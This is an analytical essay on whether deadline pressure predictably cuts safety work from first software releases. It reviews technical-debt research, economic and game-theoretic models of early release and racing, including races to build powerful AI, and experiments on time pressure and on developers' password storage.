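# Do deadline pressures predictably strip safety work from the first versions of complex systems?

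## What the question asks and what would answer it

"Ship now, fix later" describes a pattern that many people believe they see in software and other engineering, in which a team short of time releases a product before finishing the safety work and plans to finish it in later versions. The complaint has reached the US Congress. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the cybersecurity panel of the House Committee on Homeland Security, raised it when he opened a hearing of the 118th Congress. He partly blamed weak defences on a tradition of treating cybersecurity "as an add-on rather than essential" and relying on patches to repair the flaws.

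People apply the claim to AI because AI companies compete on speed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. If the pattern holds for AI too, the first very powerful systems will be released with too little work on alignment, that is, on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

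That forecast is only as reliable as the record from other industries. Researchers use "pressure" and "debt" in several senses, so testing that record requires being clear about which sense is meant.

### The terms

Deadline pressure is the state of having less time than a task seems to need, whether a manager, a customer, a law or a rival sets the limit. Researchers also call it time pressure. A team that thinks a payments app needs ten months of work, and has promised it to a bank in eight, is under deadline pressure. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, examined 5,414 sources, kept 102 papers, and found two ideas under the one name. Some researchers mean a person's feeling that time is scarce, and ask about it in questionnaires. Others mean a compressed schedule, and compute it from project records, for instance as

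(estimated time − time agreed with the customer) ÷ estimated time

which gives the payments team a value of 0.2. The feeling and the figure can come apart: a team that padded its estimate may feel no hurry at 0.2. A race between companies fits the formula badly, since nobody knows the date on which a rival will finish. Evidence from ordinary projects carries over to a race only if scarce time has much the same effect whoever causes it, and there is some reason for doubt. Kuutila and colleagues describe research that separates "challenge" pressure, such as the importance of finishing on time, from "hindrance" pressure, such as a schedule that no one could meet, and expects good effects from one and bad effects from the other.

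Safety work is work that lowers the chance or severity of harm and adds no feature a buyer sees. For the payments app, it includes a second programmer's review of the code, tests with malformed input, and a limit on password guesses. For an AI system, it includes alignment. Some cases are unclear because some protections attract buyers. End-to-end encryption, for example, is a feature buyers see when it is advertised, so a hurried team has less reason to drop it.

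The first version of a system is its first release to people outside the team that built it. If a bank's payments team uses its new app for six months and then gives it to two hundred customers as a trial, the trial release is the first version, whatever version number the developers give it.

Technical debt is the extra work that developers create for later when they take a shortcut in design or code to deliver sooner. A programmer who types the sales-tax rate into twelve places instead of storing it once saves an hour that day, but someone must then edit all twelve each time the rate changes. Ward Cunningham (1992) introduced the metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a conference report on a program for managing short-term securities, where he wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". In his account, a little debt speeds development if developers repay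 it promptly with a rewrite, and until they do, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest.

The phrase has since spread well beyond first-time code. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article for practitioners, traces debt to the tension between good engineering practice and other demands such as ship dates. But researchers now define the effects of debt more narrowly. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) defines it as a liability whose impact is "limited to internal system qualities, primarily maintainability and evolvability", meaning how easily programmers can repair and extend the code. Debt in that sense is different from lost safety work, since the twelve tax rates endanger nobody and a tidy, well-documented program may still send passwords across the network unencrypted. More technical debt near a deadline is therefore a sign of haste,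 but a researcher who finds it still has to show a loss of safety.

Security debt, meaning known security flaws that remain unfixed after release, comes closer. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025) says the concept is not well defined. It follows earlier work in treating security debt as part of technical debt, which does not fit well with the strict definition above. Security debt can also build up without a deadline. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle flaws, reports that one reason teams give for putting off security updates is fear that an update will break something else.

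Underinvestment means doing less safety work than a developer would choose if it bore all the harm its product could cause. Suppose that a fix to a location-sharing app costs $50,000 and prevents an expected $400,000 of harm to users. The developer expects lawsuits and lost customers to bring 5 percent of that harm home to it, or $20,000, and so it skips a fix that it would have made had the whole loss been its own. In general a developer underinvests when

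*sH* < *c* < *H*

where *c* is the cost of the safety work, *H* is the expected harm that the work prevents, and *s* is the share of the harm that the developer bears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a typical market failure, and gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent: the victims bear costs that are no part of the cost of developing the product.

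Deadline pressure and underinvestment can occur separately. A company with years to spare will underinvest if *s* is small enough, and a rushed team that drops a check costing more than the harm it would prevent is not underinvesting from society's point of view. Deadline pressure affects the decision through *c*, because in a race the cost of a test includes the sales lost while it runs. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, found people in and around the AI industry divided. Some expect the trillions of dollars at stake to outweigh safety every time. Others, including President Trump, point to civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to make their products safe. Liability would work by raising *s*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether existing law can do that for AI, since victims may find it hard to trace a harm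 to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for one product.

### Four claims in one

"Ship now, fix later" bundles together four claims that researchers can test apart:

1. Deadline pressure reduces safety work.
2. It reduces safety work more than other work.
3. First versions suffer more than later ones.
4. Developers later make good the loss.

A drop in safety work under deadline pressure supports the argument about AI only if safety work is cut more than other work. People with less time do less of most things, and a team that cuts a fifth of its tests along with a fifth of its planned features has shown no special disregard for safety. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* describes a plain reduction among security testers whose job is to attack a system. They report that tight timelines force them to pick some targets and leave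 other parts under-tested. The paper also describes a disproportionate reduction in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain handle customers' money. Rapid release cycles and strong economic incentives there can push teams to put working functions ahead of security testing and audits. To measure a disproportionate reduction, a researcher needs figures for both safety work and other work on the same project.

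Testing the claim about first versions requires comparing them with later releases, and the answer could go either way. Before its first release, a team has no users, no reports of attacks and often no income, so it has little information and is strongly tempted to hurry. But the company has promised customers dates for later versions, and those versions add new code to old code.

How much this matters depends on whether developers later fix the first version. If they do so within months, the harm falls on early users, but if they never do, everything built on that version inherits its weaknesses. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a talk recorded in 2009, Cunningham said he had thought it a good idea to rush software out to get some experience with it, provided that the team then rewrote the program to reflect what it had learned. He also thought that in plenty of cases people skipped the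 rewriting, which he compared to borrowing money as if it never had to be repaid. Some harm can't be repaired. A patch does not bring back stolen medical records, and people who worry about powerful AI fear that one badly aligned system could do enough damage to leave no chance of a second version.

The loss of safety work is predictable if someone who knows only that a team has a tight deadline can guess what happened to that work better than someone who knows nothing about the team. Known cases prove only that the loss can happen. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) examined a related question using 371 releases of eight open-source projects with regular release dates, including Django, Kubernetes and GitLab. The study analysed daily snapshots of the code with SonarQube, a program that detects poor coding practice and estimates technical debt as the minutes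 of work needed to fix it. In some projects, technical debt rose before more than half of the releases, while in others it stayed roughly level. On this evidence, an approaching deadline predicts rather little about code unless one also knows which project is involved.

The effect of deadline pressure may also reverse as the pressure grows. Under the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old rule in psychology, performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. If that holds for programmers under pressure, as some of the studies in the review by Kuutila and colleagues assume, mild and severe pressure have opposite effects, and a forecaster has to know which one a team is under.

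A tendency that holds only under certain conditions could still be worth knowing about. In earlier behavioural studies, the effect of competition on risk-taking depended on context. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main result in its title. If that result held outside the laboratory, it would support a forecast about developers who are behind in a race, and a weaker forecast about the leader.

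### Three traps

Much of the evidence quoted for the claim comes only from failed projects. In *Why Did Your Project Fail?*, Cerpa and Verner (2009) gathered questionnaires on 304 software projects, kept the 235 with enough answers, and analysed only the 70 that developers considered failures. Of those, 81 percent had poor estimates. Kuutila and colleagues quote a finding that the delivery date had affected the development process in 93 percent of failed projects. Neither figure shows whether these problems were less common in successful projects. Verner gave a partial comparison in a 2006 talk on a wider study of 400 projects, including successes. The Software Practitioner (2006) reported that 75 percent of those projects were also underestimated.

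Failures made up 30 percent of the 235 projects. Learning that a project's schedule was an underestimate would raise its chance of failure from 30 percent to 0.30 × 0.81 ÷ 0.75, or about 32 percent. This estimate is rough because the samples differ and the researchers asked some respondents for one success and one failure each. Cerpa and Verner wrote that they could show relationships between factors but could only speculate about causes. Most of the 235 projects succeeded, so the talk's finding that most projects with no schedule succeeded doesn't show that deadlines cause failure. Looking only at successes is similarly misleading, because companies that shipped early and went out of business can't answer questionnaires.

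A second problem is that nobody can count all the flaws in a large program. Researchers count only the flaws that people find and report, and that number depends on how many people look and what tools they use. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported figures from Google's threat researchers showing that vulnerability disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, while AI was changing the pace of discovery. Software almost certainly did not become twice as faulty in those seven months. Even before AI, discovery rates were a poor guide to quality. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, analysed a decade of vulnerabilities in open and closed source software and found that the rate of discovery depended much more on properties outside the software than on its quality.

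An obscure first version may look free of flaws because no one has bothered to attack it, and a company that starts to look for its own flaws will look worse in the year it improves. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* raises the possibility that a steady stream of disclosures and patches is a sign of security debt, though it could as easily come from diligence.

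Ignorance of a danger is also easy to mistake for haste. The test is whether more time would have led to a safer product. For example, a photo app might publish the location where a user took each picture. If an engineer raised the problem and a manager put it off until after the launch, haste explains the flaw. If no one on the team knew that picture files can contain coordinates, another month of the same work might have changed nothing, though a month of outside review might have helped.

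Cunningham always meant his debt metaphor to describe code that honestly reflected a partial understanding of the problem. He complained in 2009 that bloggers had confused it with writing code poorly and meaning to do a good job later, which he never favoured. The programmer Martin Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, finds it useful to ask whether a team took on its debt deliberately. That is the right question, but an outsider with only the code and the release date can seldom answer it, and a deadline is a convenient explanation after the event. Kuutila and colleagues excluded papers that cited time pressure only to explain an unexpected result. Haste also causes ignorance, since a hurried team has less time to find out what it does not know.

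### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that cutting safety work benefits developers under stated assumptions, but not how often real developers face those conditions. Experiments can establish that pressure causes a change, though usually on small tasks with little at stake. Natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident varies the pressure on otherwise similar cases, can do the same for real decisions, but they are hard to find. Project records and surveys cover many working teams but leave the causes uncertain. Vulnerability records provide evidence about first versions and later repairs, although vulnerabilities are hard to count reliably. Histories of single systems give the order of events and some of the reasons people had, and before-and-after studies of reforms can indicate whether developers do more safety work once the rules or incentives change. For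 AI, researchers also need to check how much time alignment adds to a project and how AI companies have behaved when a release date was close.

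## Models of why developers cut safety work first

A developer that holds back a finished product for more safety work accepts a delay in return for a lower chance of harm later. Economists, computer scientists and management researchers have modelled this trade-off, and in most of their models sensible developers often choose to ship without the extra work. The models differ on whether looser deadlines or fewer competitors would help.

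### One more week of testing

Suppose that a company could release its product today or test it for one more week, while a rival works on something similar. Let *h* be the preemption risk for that week, meaning the chance that the rival finishes first, and let *V* be the value of being first. A week's delay then costs the company *hV* on average. The testing lowers the probability of a serious failure by *d*. A failure would do harm *L* in total, of which the company bears the share *s*, so testing saves the company *sdL*. It ships if

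*hV* > *sdL*

If being first is worth $100 million and a week's delay for testing carries a 5 percent preemption risk, the delay has an expected cost of $5 million. If the testing cuts the probability of failure by 2 percentage points and a failure would do $500 million of harm, testing saves society an expected $10 million. A company that bears 20 percent of the harm saves only $2 million by testing, so it ships without the extra week. A company that bears 60 percent saves $6 million, so it tests. The company's savings equal the cost of delay when its share of the harm is *s* = *hV* ÷ *dL*, which here is 50 percent.

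The company would lose $5 million from the delay, but its rival would gain part of that, so society may lose less. However, the example leaves out the customers' loss of a week's use of the product.

Testers tend to find the easy flaws first, so *d*, the amount by which another week of testing reduces the probability of failure, shrinks from week to week. The company that bears 60 percent of the harm will stop testing once *d* falls below about 1.7 percentage points. A company that bore all of the harm would continue until *d* fell to 1 percentage point.

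More rivals can make the company much less willing to test. If two rivals each have an independent 5 percent chance of finishing that week, the preemption risk is 9.75 percent, and the company prefers to test only if it bears more than 97.5 percent of the harm. With three rivals, delay costs $14.3 million, and even a company that bore the whole loss would ship. These calculations hold *V* fixed. If a second rival halves the value of being first, delay costs about $4.9 million and the company decides much as it did with one rival. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein modeled a similar trade-off in races between scientists who fear that someone else will publish first.

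### Why being first is worth so much in software

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that software markets give a huge advantage to the first firm to enter. A word processor is worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy may cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing, so a price war pushes revenue towards zero. Customers who have bought add-on programs and learned the commands also find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, and an early lead can decide which one. Anderson therefore thought the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in many of these markets, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

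Security also suffers for a reason that has little to do with deadlines. A company with a new operating system has to attract application developers, and compulsory security controls make their work harder. Anderson used this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and why application developers could easily bypass the controls in Windows NT. If he was right, a few more months of work might not have made those first versions much safer.

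Buyers do little to correct the problem because they can't see how secure a program is. Anderson compared the software market to a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers won't pay $3,000 for a car that may be worth $1,000, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the bad ones remain. A vendor that spends six months on security has the same trouble charging for it. Anderson put more weight on who bears the loss than on what buyers can see, as in the case of banks' liability for cash-machine fraud.

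Anderson also gave a reason to doubt the promise about version 3. In his example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is about 1 percent. (Anderson gave 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, ten times what his assumptions imply.) The defender does better by removing a whole class of bugs at once, or by keeping the security-critical part of the program small enough to check thoroughly. But keeping that part small is a design decision, and a company that puts it off until version 3 may have to rebuild much of the product.

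### Cheap repairs

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. The cost of a patch is mostly fixed. A $2 million patch would cost $20 per customer with 100,000 customers and 20 cents with ten million, whereas a carmaker with a faulty brake has to pay for every car it recalls. The larger the market, the more a software vendor gains by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later. Investment in patching and early release also reinforce each other, because a vendor that can repair quickly loses less by releasing a flawed product.

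The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* shows that a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. A likely reason is that users benefit from having even a flawed product sooner, but the monopolist collects only part of that benefit. But when two firms compete in the 2003 version, the firm whose product customers value more enters earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but more investment in patches.

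The argument for early release is most convincing when the person harmed by a bug is the buyer. Someone who loses an afternoon's work to a crash may still be glad to have had the program since spring. But if a flaw lets criminals use that person's computer to attack a stranger, the stranger is harmed and got nothing from the early release. Anderson wrote that users might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon.

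Early release also saves money if customers do some of the testing. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, assumed that bugs come to light at the rate

λ(*t*) × (*B* − *D*)

where *B* is the number of bugs at the start, *D* is the number found so far, and λ(*t*) measures how hard people are looking at time *t*. Before release, λ depends on the firm's own testers. Afterwards it grows with the number of customers whose computers send in error reports. This can be a lot of help: Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received 2.5 million crash reports a day around 2010. A bug that surfaces soon after release also does less damage to the firm's reputation, because few people have the program yet.

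Even so, August and Niculescu found that a firm should sometimes delay its release when customers report more errors. Crash reports are also a poor guide to security, because a program can leak passwords for years without crashing.

Another model, in *Patching the Cloud* (2015), raises doubts about the role of *s*. It compares a vendor whose customers run its software themselves with one that runs the software for them on its own servers. The second vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them, yet makes a larger profit. The testing example suggests that this vendor would take more care, because it bears a larger share of the cost of defects. But running the service also changes how the vendor earns its money, and a larger share of the loss leads to more safety work only if the other terms stay roughly the same.

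### Work the manager cannot see

The models so far treat a company as one person. In practice, the manager who sets a date usually can't check everything that programmers did to meet it. In *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), the operations research society INFORMS reported a story told by Robert Austin of Harvard Business School about a team writing software for a new factory. The team was running late and took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, by which time its own role would be less obvious. It met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

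*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) analyses such decisions as a game between two developers who want to impress the same manager. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) restates the game with numbers. Each developer gets a task, and with probability *p* its deadline is too short for good work. She knows whether her own deadline is too short, but not whether her colleague's is. If hers is too short, she can report a delay or take a shortcut that the manager won't notice.

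A developer who reports a delay suffers a career penalty of *C* = 4 if her colleague appears to be on time. Shortcuts hurt the company's reputation, and each developer loses *Q*₁ = 2 if one of them takes a shortcut and *Q*₂ = 3 if both do.

Consider a developer who has an impossible deadline and trusts her colleague to be honest. If she reports the delay, she looks bad only when the colleague is on time, so honesty costs her (1 − *p*)*C* on average. A shortcut costs her *Q*₁. She is honest when

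*p* ≥ 1 − *Q*₁ ÷ *C*

which is 0.5 with these numbers. When 40 percent of deadlines are impossible, honesty costs 2.4 and a shortcut costs 2, so she takes the shortcut. When 90 percent are impossible, honesty costs only 0.4, because her colleague is probably late too.

This is why slack can increase shortcuts. Adding time to every deadline lowers *p*. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the share of tasks with a shortcut can rise from zero to 40 percent, because being late has become unusual enough to be embarrassing. If more slack lowers *p* to 0.1, 10 percent of tasks still have shortcuts. Slack removes them all only if it makes every deadline possible to meet, which may be very expensive.

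Austin's remedy was for managers to keep two sets of dates. They would add time to their estimates for planning and subtract time to set developers' deadlines. Developers would then miss deadlines so often that they would feel little shame about it, and the plan would still hold.

The remedy depends on trust between the developers. Suppose that 90 percent of deadlines are impossible and each developer expects the other to hide her delays. A developer then loses 5.8 by reporting a delay and 2.9 by taking a shortcut, so both take shortcuts. Honesty and concealment are both stable, and Austin assumed that developers would settle on whichever is better for them. According to Basten and colleagues, developers who dislike risk may need an even higher *p* before they are honest. The remedy also works only for deadlines that a manager is free to invent, since missing a rival's release date does no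 less harm when everyone expects to miss it.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied the longer-term effects of hidden cuts. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications. In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it spends on production and on its capability, meaning how much it gets done per hour. Maintenance, training and work on the causes of defects raise capability after a delay, and capability declines without them.

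Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, spends 8 of them on improvement, and produces one unit an hour in the other 32. Under pressure it drops the improvement work, and output rises from 32 units to 40. If capability then falls by 5 percent a week, output is still above the original level in the fifth week, at 32.6 units, but drops to about 31 in the sixth. The team is now further behind its target than when it started, and has no time to work on the cause. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

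Managers tend to misread why output rises under pressure. In one of the paper's examples, a manager applies pressure and gets the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web-surfing, and four come from skipping training and improvement work. A manager who sees only the total concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. When output later falls, the obvious response is to apply more pressure.

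In *Capability Erosion Dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software organisations whose capabilities had diverged despite similar technology. They found that managers who look for the best workload by adjusting it a little at a time can systematically overload their teams.

Some evidence suggests that organisations can escape the trap. At Du Pont, the chemicals company, plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 percent, while costs rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. At an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months of a similar programme, but the average time between pump failures later increased from 12 months to 58. The plants that took part may have had keener managers, and the results may not apply to software, but the initial rise in costs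 at Lima fits the model well.

Repenning and Sterman seem to contradict Austin about slack. In their model a team needs time free from production to get out of trouble, while Austin wanted deadlines that most people miss. They conflict less than they seem to, because Austin also put slack into the plan. But Repenning and Sterman saw plenty of organisations with relentless pressure and little honesty. In one, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come out first. They feared that managers would punish them, so lateness kept its stigma no matter how common it was. Austin's game can also end with engineers hiding problems, and a manager who tightens deadlines without removing the fear is likely to get that result.

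In both models, people under pressure cut the work that their manager can't see. Much safety work is hard to see, because a successful review or test leaves the product looking the same as before. But documentation is also hard to see, and skipping it may endanger nobody, while some safety work, such as advertised encryption, is easy to see. Safety work is therefore cut first only where it is harder to see than other work.

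### Races between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level σ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability σ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

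Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth σ*e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1 time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

σ = μ ÷ (*en*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With enmity of 1 and μ of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

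Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
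| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, and that lead is likely to be small when there are many teams. The exception is a race that depends mainly on skill, among teams that know only their own capability. In such a race, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

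Risk is lowest in every column when teams have no information about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Later models complicate that finding. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states competing over a dangerous military technology. Learning how far apart they are makes states compete less if the gap is large, but gives them more reason to hurry if it is small. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The results probably differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, whereas firms that choose repeatedly can slow down together if each can see that the other has done so.

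The disagreement over the number of competitors is harder to resolve. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues find that merging teams makes the race safer in most situations. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist already waits longer to release its product than is best for society, so a merger could delay a product that customers would rather have now, even with bugs. *Racing to the Precipice* gives no value to getting AI sooner and treats a disaster as final, while *Sell First, Fix Later* allows for repairs. *Sell First, Fix Later* therefore better fits products whose failures a patch can undo, and *Racing to the Precipice* better fits those that could do irreversible harm.

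Counting firms may also be the wrong way to measure competition. If Anderson was right, companies race hardest when each hopes to become the only one left. A researcher who counts firms afterwards may find a single dominant one and wrongly conclude that its first version faced little competition.

*Racing to the Precipice* can't show that pressure cuts safety work more than other work, because safety is the only thing the teams in its model can cut. They can't drop a planned feature or hire more people. They also don't react to one another as the race unfolds, whereas players' unsafe choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* depended partly on how their opponent behaved.

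### What would count against the models

The testing example implies that safety work should fall when the value of being first rises, if liability and the cost of failure stay the same. It would count against this model if companies repeatedly tested just as long when being first was worth much more. Austin's game implies that shortcuts drop suddenly once impossible deadlines become common enough, so a steady rise in shortcuts as more deadlines became impossible would be evidence against it. If hurried teams were as likely to skip reviews their customers could see as reviews nobody could see, that would be evidence against the idea that teams cut safety work because it is hidden.

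To isolate the effect of competition, researchers need cases that differ in little except the number of rivals. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws shared by several vendors, and how the time to patch them varied with the number of vendors affected. This helps separate the effect of competition from the difficulty of fixing the flaw. But the study measures repair after release, and a company that patches quickly may have done very little testing beforehand.

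*Sell First, Fix Later* implies that software with cheap patches and many customers should have more bugs at release than software that is expensive to repair, such as code built permanently into a chip. It also implies that vendors of the first kind will put more effort into fixing bugs after release. Repenning and Sterman's model suggests that later versions will have problems too, because a team that skipped improvement work to finish the first version starts the second with less capability. Researchers could compare the two accounts by following one product through several releases, if they separate each version's new flaws from those it inherited.

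## Experiments with developers under time pressure

Researchers can test whether time pressure changes people's work by giving similar people the same task and hurrying only some of them. In the few such experiments on software, hurried people mostly get more done per hour, but the results differ on how much quality suffers. Other experiments, on how developers store passwords, suggest a simpler reason for missing safety work, which is that nobody asked for it.

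### Reviewing and testing in a hurry

Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, ran an experiment with 54 students taking a software engineering course at Aalto University in Finland. The students wrote test cases from a system's written requirements and reviewed those requirements for defects, such as a missing rule on what a cash machine does when it runs out of money. The first session used a cash machine and the second a web shop, with a different group under time pressure in each. The two sessions produced 97 sets of results.

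The pressure came from a scoring rule. The researchers multiplied a hurried student's marks by

1.9 − 0.02*t*

where *t* is the number of minutes spent. Finishing in 45 minutes left the marks unchanged, and taking 65 minutes cut them by 40 percent. After 45 minutes, one more minute of work paid off only if it raised the marks by more than about 2 percent.

| Average result | With time pressure | Without |
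|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Test case score | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Test case score per hour | 32.5 | 22.7 |

These averages imply that hurried students spent roughly 30 percent less time. Their test cases were as good as the other students', and they found 9 percent fewer defects, a difference that could be due to chance. Haste may still have done harm. The 95 percent confidence interval for defects found runs from a loss of about 0.6 standard deviations to a gain of 0.2, and at the lower end hurried reviewers would miss more than a quarter of the defects that others find.

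Students who spent longer found more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that pressure had not made anyone worse at finding defects, and that any loss came from having less time. Deadlines can still cause that loss, because they reduce the time available. The researchers also counted defects without weighing their severity, so a reviewer who found three trivial contradictions scored higher than one who found a single way to steal money.

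Earlier experiments found clearer losses. In a manual testing experiment that Mäntylä and Itkonen published in 2013, hurried testers found fewer defects each but 71 percent more per hour, so they must have worked less than 58 percent as long as the others. The comparison is weaker because the two groups worked in different settings. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg gave programmers a low estimate of how long a task should take, the programmers spent less effort and made more errors, but only ten people took part.

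In 2005, Topi, Valacich and Hoffer studied people writing database queries. According to the text of *Time Pressure*, people with less time wrote fewer correct queries overall and no more per minute. A table in the same paper lists no effect on correctness, so it is uncertain whether correctness fell, but neither the text nor the table shows a gain in speed.

Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the difference. A reviewer who skims a specification may still catch most of its defects, whereas a query is either right or wrong. Safety work includes both types. Hunting for bugs resembles reviewing a specification, and designing an encryption algorithm resembles writing a query. The researchers give encryption design as an example of work that managers shouldn't rush. In the wider literature, Kuutila and colleagues report that most high-quality studies found higher productivity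 and lower quality under time pressure.

None of these experiments let people give up safety work to finish something else. In the Finnish experiment, reviewing and testing were the whole job. Austin's model predicts shortcuts where a manager can't see them, but here the researchers checked every reported defect, and a student who skimped lost marks. The results are therefore evidence on whether pressure reduces safety work, but not on whether it reduces safety work more than other work.

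### When nobody asks for security

A website should store each password as a hash, a scrambled value that is very hard to turn back into the password, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues tested whether developers do this without being told, first with 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) and then with 20 more in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018).

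The students had to write the registration process for a university social network. Half were asked to store passwords securely, and the other half received instructions that didn't mention security. Of the 20 students who were asked, 14 tried and 12 achieved some level of security. Of the other 20, only two tried, and both gave up.

Many of the students who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) checked this by posing as a start-up and hiring freelancers to finish the registration code for a sports photo site. Of the 21 freelancers whose instructions asked for security, 13 delivered it in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 whose instructions did not.

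If a freelancer left passwords in plain text, the supposed start-up asked for secure storage. It asked 18 freelancers, and 12 of them then hashed the passwords. Freelancers spent a median of just over three hours adding security, successfully or not, on a job that typically took three days.

The researchers set no deadline, so a tight schedule from the client can't explain why most freelancers left security out until someone asked. A few did mention lack of time, perhaps because they had other work. Money also seemed to matter. When the job offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. When it didn't, 12 of 18 accepted at €100. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add the protection. Freelancers apparently regarded security as extra work that a client has to order and pay for.

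Asking for security didn't make up for what some developers didn't know. Eight of the 43 freelancers ended up using Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and one of them believed the result was "very tough to decrypt". Another week would probably not have helped a developer who thought Base64 was safe. Only 11 of the 43 final versions scored 6 out of 7 for security, the highest score anyone reached.

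*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that developers employed by companies did better than students and freelancers, but the security of their work still varied with whether the instructions asked for it.

These results support the rival explanation that, at least for passwords, developers can leave out safety work without any deadline pressure. The researchers never varied the time available, so the results don't show that deadlines are harmless. The two explanations may also be connected, if a client in a hurry is more likely to write a specification that lists only features.

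An experiment could separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of asking for security by varying both. Suppose a tight deadline cut the share of secure submissions from 62 percent, the rate among freelancers who were asked for security, to 40 percent. Researchers would need nearly 80 developers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. At €200 per developer, two groups would cost about €32,000 in fees.

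### From an hour to a year

Using students is probably not the main weakness of these experiments. Students, freelancers and company developers differed in how well they stored passwords, but the request made a difference in all three groups. Naiakshina and colleagues therefore consider students suitable for comparing conditions, though not for estimating how secure professional code is. An accounting experiment by McDaniel, cited by Mäntylä and colleagues, also found an effect among professionals. Time pressure made the 179 auditors, whose job is also to check other people's work, more efficient but less effective.

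The length of the task is a bigger problem. A one-hour experiment would record the early gain in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap but not the later loss. It would also miss exhaustion and the problems caused by building new code on top of a shortcut.

The pressure was also mild compared with that on a programmer who expects to lose a job over a missed deadline. Taking part in the Finnish experiment was worth 3.6 percent of the total course marks, and the researchers thought they had probably applied a nearly ideal amount of pressure.

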